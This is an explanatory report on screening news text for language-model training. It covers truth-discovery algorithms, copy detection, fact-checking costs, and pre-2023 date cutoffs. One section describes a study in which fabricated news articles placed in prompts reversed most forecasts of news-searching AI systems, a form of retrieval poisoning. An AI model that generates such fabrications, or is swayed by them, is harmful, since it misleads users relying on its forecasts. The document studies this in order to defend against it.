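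### Scoring sources and claims in turns

Truth discovery has to solve a circular problem. A claim is more credible if reliable sources make it, and a source is more reliable if its claims are true, but at the start neither is known. TruthFinder, a method that Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, gives every website the same starting score and then updates two sets of scores in turns:

claim's score = 1 − the product of (1 − site's score) over all sites that make the claim

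site's score = the average score of its claims

If two sites that each score 0.8 make the same claim, the claim scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96. Sites that often agree with others gain influence, and the process repeats until the scores settle.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied a related method to the web at Google. They defined a source's accuracy, *A*, as the probability that it gives the right value for a fact, such as a person's nationality. If there are *n* possible wrong values, the chance that the source gives the value *v* when the true value is *v*\* is

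*A* if *v* = *v*\*, and (1 − *A*) ÷ *n* otherwise

Every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8. Bayes' theorem then gives each stated value a probability, and a source's new accuracy is the average probability of the values it gave. If there are 10 possible false values (*n* = 10), a source is at first 40 times as likely to give the true value as any particular false one. A value with one more supporter than its rival is therefore 40 times as probable.

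Google's software had extracted 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages, and it introduced far more errors than the pages contained. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five extraction programs that looked for Barack Obama's nationality on eight pages. Four pages gave the USA, two gave Kenya and two gave nothing, but together the programs returned each country 12 times. The full method therefore also estimates how reliable each program is and whether a page stated what the program extracted.

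The resulting trust scores covered 119 million pages and were almost unrelated to PageRank. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust. The researchers checked a sample of facts from each of 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

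Truth discovery works better when it starts from facts that someone has already verified. Setting the initial scores from Freebase, a large public database, cut the method's average squared error from 0.105 to 0.054, although Freebase also supplied many of the answers used in the test. Relying on Freebase limited what the method could judge, because the software matched each name to a database entry. It would probably have ignored an invented NASA engineer, who had no entry. A quotation would not have fitted the software's format of subject, relation and value.

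### Copies that look like confirmation

Both update rules treat every source as independent. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how they fail when sources copy from each other, using five websites that list the employers of five computer scientists. Only Site 1 lists all five employers correctly. Sites 4 and 5 copied from Site 3, and Site 5 introduced an error of its own.

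| Researcher | Site 1 (all correct) | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
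| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets three of the five wrong, and scoring the sources makes the errors worse. Under Google's simpler rule, with the starting values above, one round would lower Site 1's estimated accuracy from 0.8 to about 0.41 and raise Site 3's to 0.99. The next round would give even more weight to the copied errors.

Shared mistakes can reveal copying. Two independent sites will often give the same true value, because there is only one, but they will rarely make the same mistake. Suppose a site is wrong 20% of the time, there are ten possible wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Under the paper's formulas, two sites are only 1.2 times as likely to share a true value if one copied from the other than if they are independent, but 40 times as likely to share a false one. The three false values shared by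 Sites 3 and 4 are therefore very strong evidence of copying. Ignoring Sites 4 and 5 corrects the answers for DeWitt and Halevy and leaves a three-way tie on Carey, which is then decided by Site 1's better record.

Using shared errors to detect copying requires knowing which values are false, so the method also alternates between estimating copying and estimating truth. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that allowing for copying can make truth discovery ten to a hundred times slower. In 2015 Google's researchers still considered copy detection across billions of web sources an open problem.

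Copied news is easier to recognise than copied database entries when the wording survives. MinHash, which many pipelines already run, would group most reprints of an agency story, and a developer could count each group as one source. MinHash would miss a version that a reporter has rewritten in new words, even if it keeps the quotation. Identical quotations do not prove copying, since two reporters at the same press conference should print the same words. A credit such as "told the Associated Press" would help to distinguish a copied quotation from one the reporter heard in person.

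### What a confirmation is worth

An example shows how much copying matters. The imaginary newspaper from the discussion of domain labels has fabrications in 20 of its 1,000 articles. If each article makes one claim, the odds that a claim is true are 980 to 20, or 49 to 1. If an independent outlet carries a true claim with probability 0.4 and a false one with probability 0.05, then by Bayes' theorem its confirmation multiplies the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.05, or 8. The absence of confirmation multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63.

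| What two other outlets do | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both confirm independently | 64 | 3,136 to 1 | 99.97% |
| One confirms, one is silent | 5.1 | 248 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Both reprint the newspaper's story | 1 | 49 to 1 | 98% |
| Both are silent | 0.40 | 19.5 to 1 | 95.1% |

Syndicated copies leave the odds that a story is true unchanged because an outlet that reprints automatically would run the story whether or not it was true. A developer who mistook two reprints for independent confirmations would overstate the odds by a factor of 64. Partial copying also makes a match much weaker evidence. If an outlet reprints the story automatically half the time and otherwise reports independently, and the developer can't tell which happened, a match multiplies the odds by (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 1.33, compared with 8 for a report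 known to be independent.

Silence from other outlets is weak evidence that a claim is false, because they ignore most true stories too. Among the 1,000 claims, about 353 true ones and 18 false ones would get no confirmation from either outlet. Deleting these would cut the false share from 2% to 0.3% but would also discard more than a third of the newspaper's true claims, about 20 for every false one removed.

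A developer could instead upweight only corroborated articles. If the model trained on every article 2.9 times, as GPT-3 did on pages linked from Reddit, the 20 false claims would appear 58 times during training. Training on uncorroborated articles only once would reduce that to about 24 and keep every true article in the training data. This requires a reliable way to match claims between outlets, which the example assumes.

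### Quotations with only one source

The example also depends on other outlets being able to report the claim. If a person gives an interview to one newspaper, other outlets can only copy the quotation, whether it is genuine or invented. The absence of independent reports then leaves the odds at about 49 to 1, and a rule requiring a second source would delete every genuine exclusive along with the false ones. It would also remove much local and investigative reporting, where only one reporter may have attended the meeting or seen the documents.

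Later coverage can make an exclusive look corroborated. Other outlets repeat a striking quotation and credit the newspaper that published it, but each repetition still depends on the original reporter.

A developer can still check some details around a quotation, such as whether the speaker exists, holds the stated job and was at the event. Those checks might have exposed some of Space Daily's experts, but not the Cody Enterprise's false quotations from real officials, because a training pipeline cannot ask the officials what they said.

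Quotations from public material, such as a blog or a meeting transcript, are easier to check. For these, the original is better evidence than any number of other news reports.

### How language models weigh conflicting sources

Several recent studies have examined whether language models do this weighing by themselves, by putting conflicting or fabricated text into a model's prompt and observing its answers. They do not test whether a model does so during pretraining, when nobody asks it to choose between accounts.

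In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of tables about a fictional person, place or event. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the researchers measured how naming a fictional source for each table changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers.

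Repetition reversed these preferences. When two social media users contradicted a government agency, with a separate table for each source, all 13 models favored the users, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. Showing one user's table twice produced a shift of 30 points, although it added no source. Naming both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6 points. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. A syndicated story would benefit from the same weakness if a search returned several copies.

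Instructing models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues also trained one small model further and gave it a prompt about credibility, which together cut the effect by 78% in comparisons between government agencies and social media users. The tables isolate the effect of the source well, but they leave out the style and detail that also make real news reports persuasive.

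In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named, real news outlet had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figures ranged from a third of the true value to three times it. Across nearly 670,000 trials, how far a model changed its answer correlated very weakly with both the outlet's reliability (0.03, where zero means no relationship) and its popularity (0.07). When two outlets of different reliability gave the same figure, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time.

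The apparent conflict between the two studies may come from what they compared. Schuster and colleagues mostly compared different types of source side by side, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news outlets one at a time. A model could favour a government registry over an anonymous user and still treat a careful newspaper much like a careless one.

Ignorance about outlets explains only part of the second result. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to rate each outlet before answering, the ratings correlated with published reliability scores at 0.41. Changes in the models' answers then followed their own ratings fairly well (0.46) but the published scores only weakly (0.09). Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures, but no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the results may not hold for the leading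 models of late 2026.

### Can a model recognise an invented article?

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied systems that search the news to forecast share prices, elections and sports results. They had a language model write false news reports that supported a chosen forecast. When one of these reports was in the prompt, 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had opposed it changed to agree with it. A genuine article in the same position changed forecasts about a third as often.

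The researchers then showed four models 975 passages one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |

These false alarms would make the test nearly useless as a filter. For the imaginary newspaper with 20 fabrications in 1,000 articles, a test with the average rates would flag all 20 and about 450 genuine articles, so only 4% of the flags would be correct. The models could not look up events after their training, and real news can be as surprising as invented news. A training pipeline has the same problem whenever it uses an older model to check newer articles.

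Yet when Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one in 94% of cases, compared with 20% by guessing. The models could evidently rank the passages by how suspicious they looked, but could not tell how suspicious a passage had to be to count as fabricated. No developer knows in advance that a group contains exactly one fabrication, but a developer could still use the ranking to choose which articles to investigate. If the newspaper's 1,000 articles were split into 200 groups of five, with the 20 fabrications in different groups, picking the most suspicious article in each group would catch about 19. Someone would then have to check 200 articles instead of 470. This assumes that the models would be as accurate on ordinary newspaper fabrications, which nobody has tested.

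Invented events were also easier to spot than altered facts. A real article with one changed figure passed the researchers' filter. The Cody and Ars Technica articles resemble this case because they contained false words in reports on real events.

In one forecasting system, a supervising component reviewed the forecasts of ten agents. In 29% of the runs with a false article, it recorded that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. The system had no rule for using this lack of corroboration. The supervisor could overrule the agents only when its confidence was high, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs.

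Models judge a claim much better when they are given an existing fact-check of it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on about 6,000 claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Standard models working unaided had F1 scores between about 0.1 and 0.3 out of 1, and web search improved results only moderately. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the scores by 233% on average, and the highest score was 0.90. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so a model mainly had to find the right one and repeat it. This would help catch known falsehoods, but no such summary exists for an invented expert whom nobody has investigated.

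### What developers check now

Several steps in training pipelines published in 2025 and 2026 resemble fact-checking but do not compare a document's claims with independent sources. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) acknowledges that its pipeline does not verify whether the documents it keeps are correct. *AFCS* (2026) describes extracting individual facts from documents and writing new training text about each one. The supporting evidence comes from the same document, so the method can show that an article quoted "Dr. Katherine Chen" but not that she exists, and it could create more training text about her.

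*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to count the incorrect factual claims in documents from a large collection, and gave the counts to an AI agent that was designing rules for selecting training text. The agent could also use length, variety of wording, topic, and how predictable the text was. Neither of the two best rules used the error counts. The agent was rewarded for better predictions of similar text or higher benchmark scores, not for factual accuracy. The counts were also harder to use because they covered only part of the collection.

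Estimates of how much text contains errors vary widely. Meng and colleagues used Gemini to examine documents and found at least one incorrect claim in about 28% of them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports factual errors in only 1.8% of real documents, compared with 9% to 15% of synthetic ones. The two studies used different collections and instructions, but the fifteenfold gap between 28% and 1.8% suggests that the number of errors a model finds depends heavily on how researchers word the instructions. A further 31% of the real documents in the second study had no checkable factual content, because they were mainly opinion or concerned personal, obscure or unverifiable subjects. An article about an unknown expert could easily fall into that group, and a filter that removed only documents with proven errors would keep it.

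Some methods check parts of a document separately. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes removing incorrect claims one by one and joining the rest into new training text. This keeps more good material than deleting whole articles, but the researchers used it for finetuning, a later and much smaller stage of training than pretraining.

### What could run over a whole corpus

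Looking up the people quoted is probably the simplest useful check. Software could extract each quoted expert's name, job and employer, then search the employer's website, professional registers and publication databases. Like a reference check in scholarship, this works best where good records exist. Suppose a search finds 90% of real NASA engineers but also returns a misleading match for 5% of invented ones. If the odds that a quoted engineer is real were 49 to 1 before the search, finding nothing would cut them to about 5 to 1. For a shopper interviewed in the street, whom a search might find only 10% of the time, the odds would barely change. A failed search is therefore worth following up for the engineer but not for the shopper.

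In a quotation lookup, the developer would search for the exact words in speeches, transcripts, press releases and the speaker's own writing. A match in the speaker's own writing would be strong evidence that the quotation is real. A failed search would matter only if the article claimed to quote a public document, as Ars Technica did with Shambaugh's blog, and the developer had collected that document.

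Claim clustering would group articles about the same event, separate independent reports from copies, and compare what they say. It could show, for example, that one article reports an arrest while four others report only a fine. However, it depends on extracting claims accurately, and extraction caused most of the errors in Google's project. For many local stories, it would also find nothing to compare.

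Checking every document thoroughly would be too expensive. *Olmo 3* began with 252.6 billion web documents and still had 38.7 billion after applying simple rules. Even at one cent per document, checking the remainder would cost $387 million. Just running a modest model over a corpus takes a lot of computation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, estimates that running a classifier with 8 billion parameters over its whole corpus would take more than 200,000 GPU-hours. A cascade of classifiers cut this more than tenfold. The classifier selected documents rich in facts but did not verify those facts.

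Human experts would be slower and would not always agree. When Yandex had specialists write factual questions to test its models, it corrected about 20% of the initial annotations after independent reviewers disagreed. Many of those corrections clarified ambiguous wording rather than fixing false answers, but automated claim checking would also encounter ambiguous wording.

Checking only favoured news sources would be much cheaper. At ten cents an article, checking the 186,507 articles in the newspaper audit would cost less than $19,000. If a developer upweights these sources, a missed fabrication in them will also be repeated the most in training. The developer could wait several months before the extra training passes on these articles, and check them again first. By then, a misquoted person may have complained, another outlet may have investigated, or the publisher may have issued a correction.

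## Training only on text from before 2023

A date cutoff, which allows only text written before a chosen date, would spare developers much of this checking. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so very little earlier text can have come from a chatbot. Some researchers therefore want to preserve older text as a clean source of training data for future models.

### The comparison with pre-nuclear steel

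Nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout that contaminated newly made steel. Builders of very sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for steel made before 1945, according to Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors*. One source was the German fleet that Admiral Ludwig von Reuter sank in 1919 to keep it from the British.

John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, compared text from before ChatGPT to low-background steel in tweets and blog posts, according to *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025). The Register (2025) reports that he registered the domain lowbackgroundsteel.ai in March 2023 and used the site to describe collections that predate the AI boom, such as a February 2020 snapshot of public software. He told the outlet that he had not come up with the comparison.

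*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, proposes a legal duty for companies with large stores of older data to share them with newcomers for payment. A trusted body, such as an international organisation, could hold the data, and a global fund could collect royalties from developers who train on it.

Burden and colleagues' main technical concern is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on AI output lose the rarer features of human text. In their example, 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has an 82% chance of containing no red hats, and a model that learned from such a sample would write only about blue ones. Its output would then make red hats rarer in the next collection of training text. The researchers also worry that companies with older data have an advantage that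 newcomers cannot buy.

Neither concern is about accuracy. Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds* repeats Chiodo's description of everything before the date as "safe, fine, clean", by which he meant free of contamination by AI. An article from 2005 with no AI text in it can still quote an invented person.

There is good evidence that older text contains little AI writing. In the newspaper audit, Russell and colleagues found that the detector Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 national opinion pieces from before December 2022. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI text grew by only 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023.

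However, Pangram mostly recognises the style of chatbots. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that it flagged 98.5% of text from models with chat training but only 9.2% of text from the same models before that training. Many models available before ChatGPT had no chat training. But even if all five flagged opinion pieces came from such models, and Pangram caught only 9.2% of their output, the true number of AI-written pieces would be about 54, or 1.1%. The web estimate is weaker evidence, because Visokay and colleagues measured the detector's mistakes on the assumption that early crawls contained little AI text.

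### Dating a web page

A developer can apply the cutoff to either the date a crawler copied a page or the publication date the page gives. The crawl date is safer because the publisher does not control it. A copy that Common Crawl made in October 2022 cannot contain anything written later. But the crawl date is only the latest possible date for the text, and new crawls also contain a lot of old text.

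*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured which versions various models predicted best. The open model RedPajama had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but it best predicted versions from around mid-2019. This was because more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, whose 2023 crawls contain versions of pages dating back to 2016. Deduplication had missed many extra copies, including some that differed only in spacing or citation numbers.

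A cutoff by crawl date would therefore discard old text along with new. This would often do no harm, because an earlier crawl contains the same page. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 30% to 40% of the addresses in the 2024 and 2025 crawls it used were new to Common Crawl. The old text lost would be whatever no crawler had copied before the cutoff, such as a newspaper archive that first went online in 2024.

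To recover that text, a developer would have to trust publication dates, which Burden and colleagues warn are easy to change. New writing can also carry an old date without anyone intending to deceive. Russell and colleagues found a reporter who had apparently republished stories from 2021 in AI-assisted versions in 2025. If such a version kept its original date, a filter based on publication dates would admit it. A filter based on when each address was first crawled would also admit it if the publisher had rewritten the page at the same address. The researchers retrieved the original stories from the Internet Archive, and a developer could likewise train on the older copy of a page.

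### Fabrications from before chatbots

Jayson Blair resigned from The New York Times in May 2003, after an editor at another newspaper noticed that one of his articles resembled that paper's reporting. The Times investigated and found problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles he had written since he began national assignments in October 2002. He had invented comments and scenes, copied from other publications and claimed to be reporting from places he had not visited. One article described the father of Jessica Lynch, an American soldier captured in Iraq, standing on a porch that overlooked tobacco fields and cattle pastures, though the porch had no such view. The family noticed the error but did not complain to the Times.

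Claas Relotius, a prize-winning reporter at the German magazine Der Spiegel, invented people, quotations and scenes for years. His colleague Juan Moreno became suspicious while they were working on an article about the US-Mexico border, and gathered evidence against him. In December 2018 the magazine announced that Relotius had admitted to fabrication in at least 14 articles. Der Spiegel was known for its large fact-checking department, which had not stopped him.

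Both publications kept the articles in their archives. The Times attached corrections, and Der Spiegel initially left the text unchanged under a notice about the allegations. Blair wrote before Common Crawl existed, so Common Crawl's copies of his articles could include the corrections if the extraction software kept them. Relotius published for years while Common Crawl was running, and copies of his articles from before December 2018 would carry no warning but would still pass a cutoff at the end of 2022.

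One advantage of older text is that other people have had longer to find its faults. A developer could delete the articles that the two publications identified, but a fabrication published last month may not have been identified yet.

Older text probably also contains fewer fabrications, because inventing them took more work. Blair took about six months to write his 36 faulty articles, whereas a chatbot can write that many in an afternoon. No study measures how the rate in newspapers has changed, but in the *Lancet* audit of medical papers, the share with fabricated references rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. If fabrication in newspapers rose similarly, a cutoff would exclude most of the increase but not the fabrications in older articles.

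### What a model loses without recent text

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how quickly training text becomes outdated. They took three web collections, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection. They then tested the models on text from other years and calculated

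excess loss = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*)

Here *L*(*s*, *t*) is the error of a model trained on text from year *s* when it predicts text from year *t*. Subtracting the error of a model trained on year *t* corrects for some years being harder to predict than others. The excess error grew smoothly with the gap between the two years. It was also larger when the training text was older than the test text, as happens with a cutoff, than when the training text was newer.

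Some of that excess would not matter to users. The number of websites in the three collections doubled or tripled in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage, so the measurements partly reflect that change. The collections also contain more AI text in recent years, and a developer may not care whether a model predicts it well. But the drift began long before 2022, so AI text cannot explain all of it.

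Öncel and colleagues tested knowledge more directly. They took six open models with training cutoffs in December 2023 or August 2024, trained them further on educational web pages from later crawls, and asked them questions drawn from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score on events after the original cutoff rose by 0.043, and five of the six models improved. The average score on earlier events also rose, by 0.027, so some of the benefit came from extra training in general. The part specific to new events may be as small as 0.016.

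That loss is modest, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters and were missing only a year or two of text. The gain also grew for more recent events. A developer who adopted a 2022 cutoff today would leave out four years of text, and some of the resulting mistakes would be serious. The cutoff is meant to keep false news out of training, but it could lead the model to write more false news. For example, the model might call Donald Trump a former president, as an AI-generated article in the newspaper audit did.

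Retrieval can give a model recent facts that it wasn't trained on, but it seems to make up for only part of the accuracy lost by using older training text. Dai, Teehan and Ren, who created the news questions that Öncel and colleagues used, found that retrieval could improve accuracy but that performance still declined as the training text aged.

Retrieval can also reintroduce fabricated content, as it probably did when chatbots described the invented disease bixonimania. A model trained only on text from before 2023 would have even less background knowledge for judging a false article than the models whose forecasts changed when they were given a single fabricated report.

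Fabrications are easier to remove from retrieval than from a trained model. Once a publisher deletes an article and search engines drop it, a retrieval system can no longer find it, but a model that learned a false claim in training may need retraining. A retrieval system also has to check only the few documents that answer a particular question, although it must do this within seconds.

### A cutoff for a Swedish publisher

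A publisher's archive is well suited to a date cutoff, because the publisher should know when each article first appeared. It can also contain old articles that no crawler ever copied. *Reading the News*, for example, describes how researchers at the publisher Bonnier News collected 21.7 million Swedish articles published from 1991 to 2026, kept 14.6 million, and used them to adapt an existing model to journalism.

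The paper gives no counts by year. If Bonnier's publications produced the same amount in each of the 35 years, a cutoff at the end of 2022 would remove about three years' worth, or 1.25 million articles and 730 million of the 8.5 billion tokens. The true figures could be considerably higher if the archive holds more from recent years.

Training on the archive taught the model facts. On Swedish quiz questions, where 0 means guessing and 100 a perfect score, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 60 to 71 in its best version. On a test of facts about Sweden, it rose from 21 to 42. The quizzes go back to 2009, and the researchers removed the current-affairs category, so articles from before 2023 might account for most of that gain. But Bonnier wants the model for editorial tools, and reporters covering current news would notice if it knew nothing about the past four years.

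The filters would catch few fabrications from before or after the cutoff. They require, among other things, a headline, at least 20 words and a high score for being in Swedish. The paper describes no check for false claims or AI text. One rule may incidentally remove some AI text because it excludes republished press releases, many of which companies now write with AI.

Other steps could make the problem worse. The cleaning software strips bylines and notices to readers, and it might remove some corrections too. When several articles are nearly identical, the pipeline keeps only the longest. If two Bonnier newspapers run the same story and one later deletes an invented quotation, the model would learn from the uncorrected version because it is longer. A story that a reporter had extensively rewritten with AI would count as a separate article, because the pipeline treats two texts as duplicates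 only if they differ by less than about a fifth.

### Stricter checks on later text

A developer could instead accept most older text and apply stricter checks to anything newer. The options differ in what they let through.

| Rule | What it removes | What it still admits |
|---|---|---|
| Only pages crawled before December 2022 | All text from ChatGPT and later chatbots, and all later knowledge | Older fabrications |
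| Only pages that give an earlier publication date | Most chatbot text | Older fabrications, and rewritten pages with old dates |
| Later text only if a detector labels it human-written | Most articles written wholly by AI | Fabrications by people, and some AI-edited text |
| Later text only after checks on names and quotations | Some invented experts and misquotations | Invented words from private conversations |

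The newspaper audit allows a rough comparison of a hard cutoff with a detector. Leaving aside the mixed articles, a cutoff would remove every faulty article from the summer of 2025, along with about 13 sound articles for each faulty one. Deleting only the articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated would remove a third of the faulty articles, along with 1.4 sound articles for each faulty one removed.

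The cutoff's greater reach is less of an advantage than it seems, because older articles contain errors too. If articles from before 2023 contain errors as often as 2025 articles labelled as human-written, about 5% of them are faulty. Deleting AI-generated articles from the 2025 collection would also leave about 5% of the remaining articles faulty, while keeping most of that year's news. This comparison relies on the audit's small hand check and counts all errors, not just fabrications. A cutoff would become more attractive if AI text became much more common or detectors became less accurate.

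Checking the newer text more carefully may also be affordable, because a model seems to need little of it. Öncel and colleagues found that 6 billion tokens of pages with high educational scores taught their models about as much as 40 billion tokens chosen less strictly. At 1,000 tokens a page, 6 billion tokens is 6 million pages, which would cost $600,000 to check at ten cents each, a tiny fraction of the cost of checking a whole web collection. For Bonnier, checking 1.25 million recent articles at the same rate would cost $125,000, and its editors could ask their own reporters about doubtful quotations. However, Öncel and colleagues chose pages for educational value, so they did not test whether a collection selected for accuracy would work as well.

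Electronic Design reports that detector builders can now use stainless steel and titanium made for low radioactivity instead of steel salvaged from old ships. Newsrooms could produce the equivalent in text by keeping recordings and notes for new articles and giving developers a record of what an editor had verified.

Older text would remain useful under these softer rules. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes more than 150 experiments in which models trained on 114 months of Common Crawl in chronological order. Models that trained only on the newest pages forgot much of what they had learned from older ones, and mixing older text back in was essential to prevent this. Öncel and colleagues saw little forgetting, probably in part because their new crawls contained so many old pages. A developer could take this older text from crawls made before December 2022, after removing known fabrications such as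 those by Blair and Relotius.

Bonnier could also use its older articles to test a detector of AI text. Almost any flag on an article from before 2020 would be a false alarm, so the share of these articles flagged would show roughly how often the detector wrongly flags Swedish news. To measure how much AI text the detector misses, Bonnier would need Swedish articles that it knows a chatbot wrote or rewrote.
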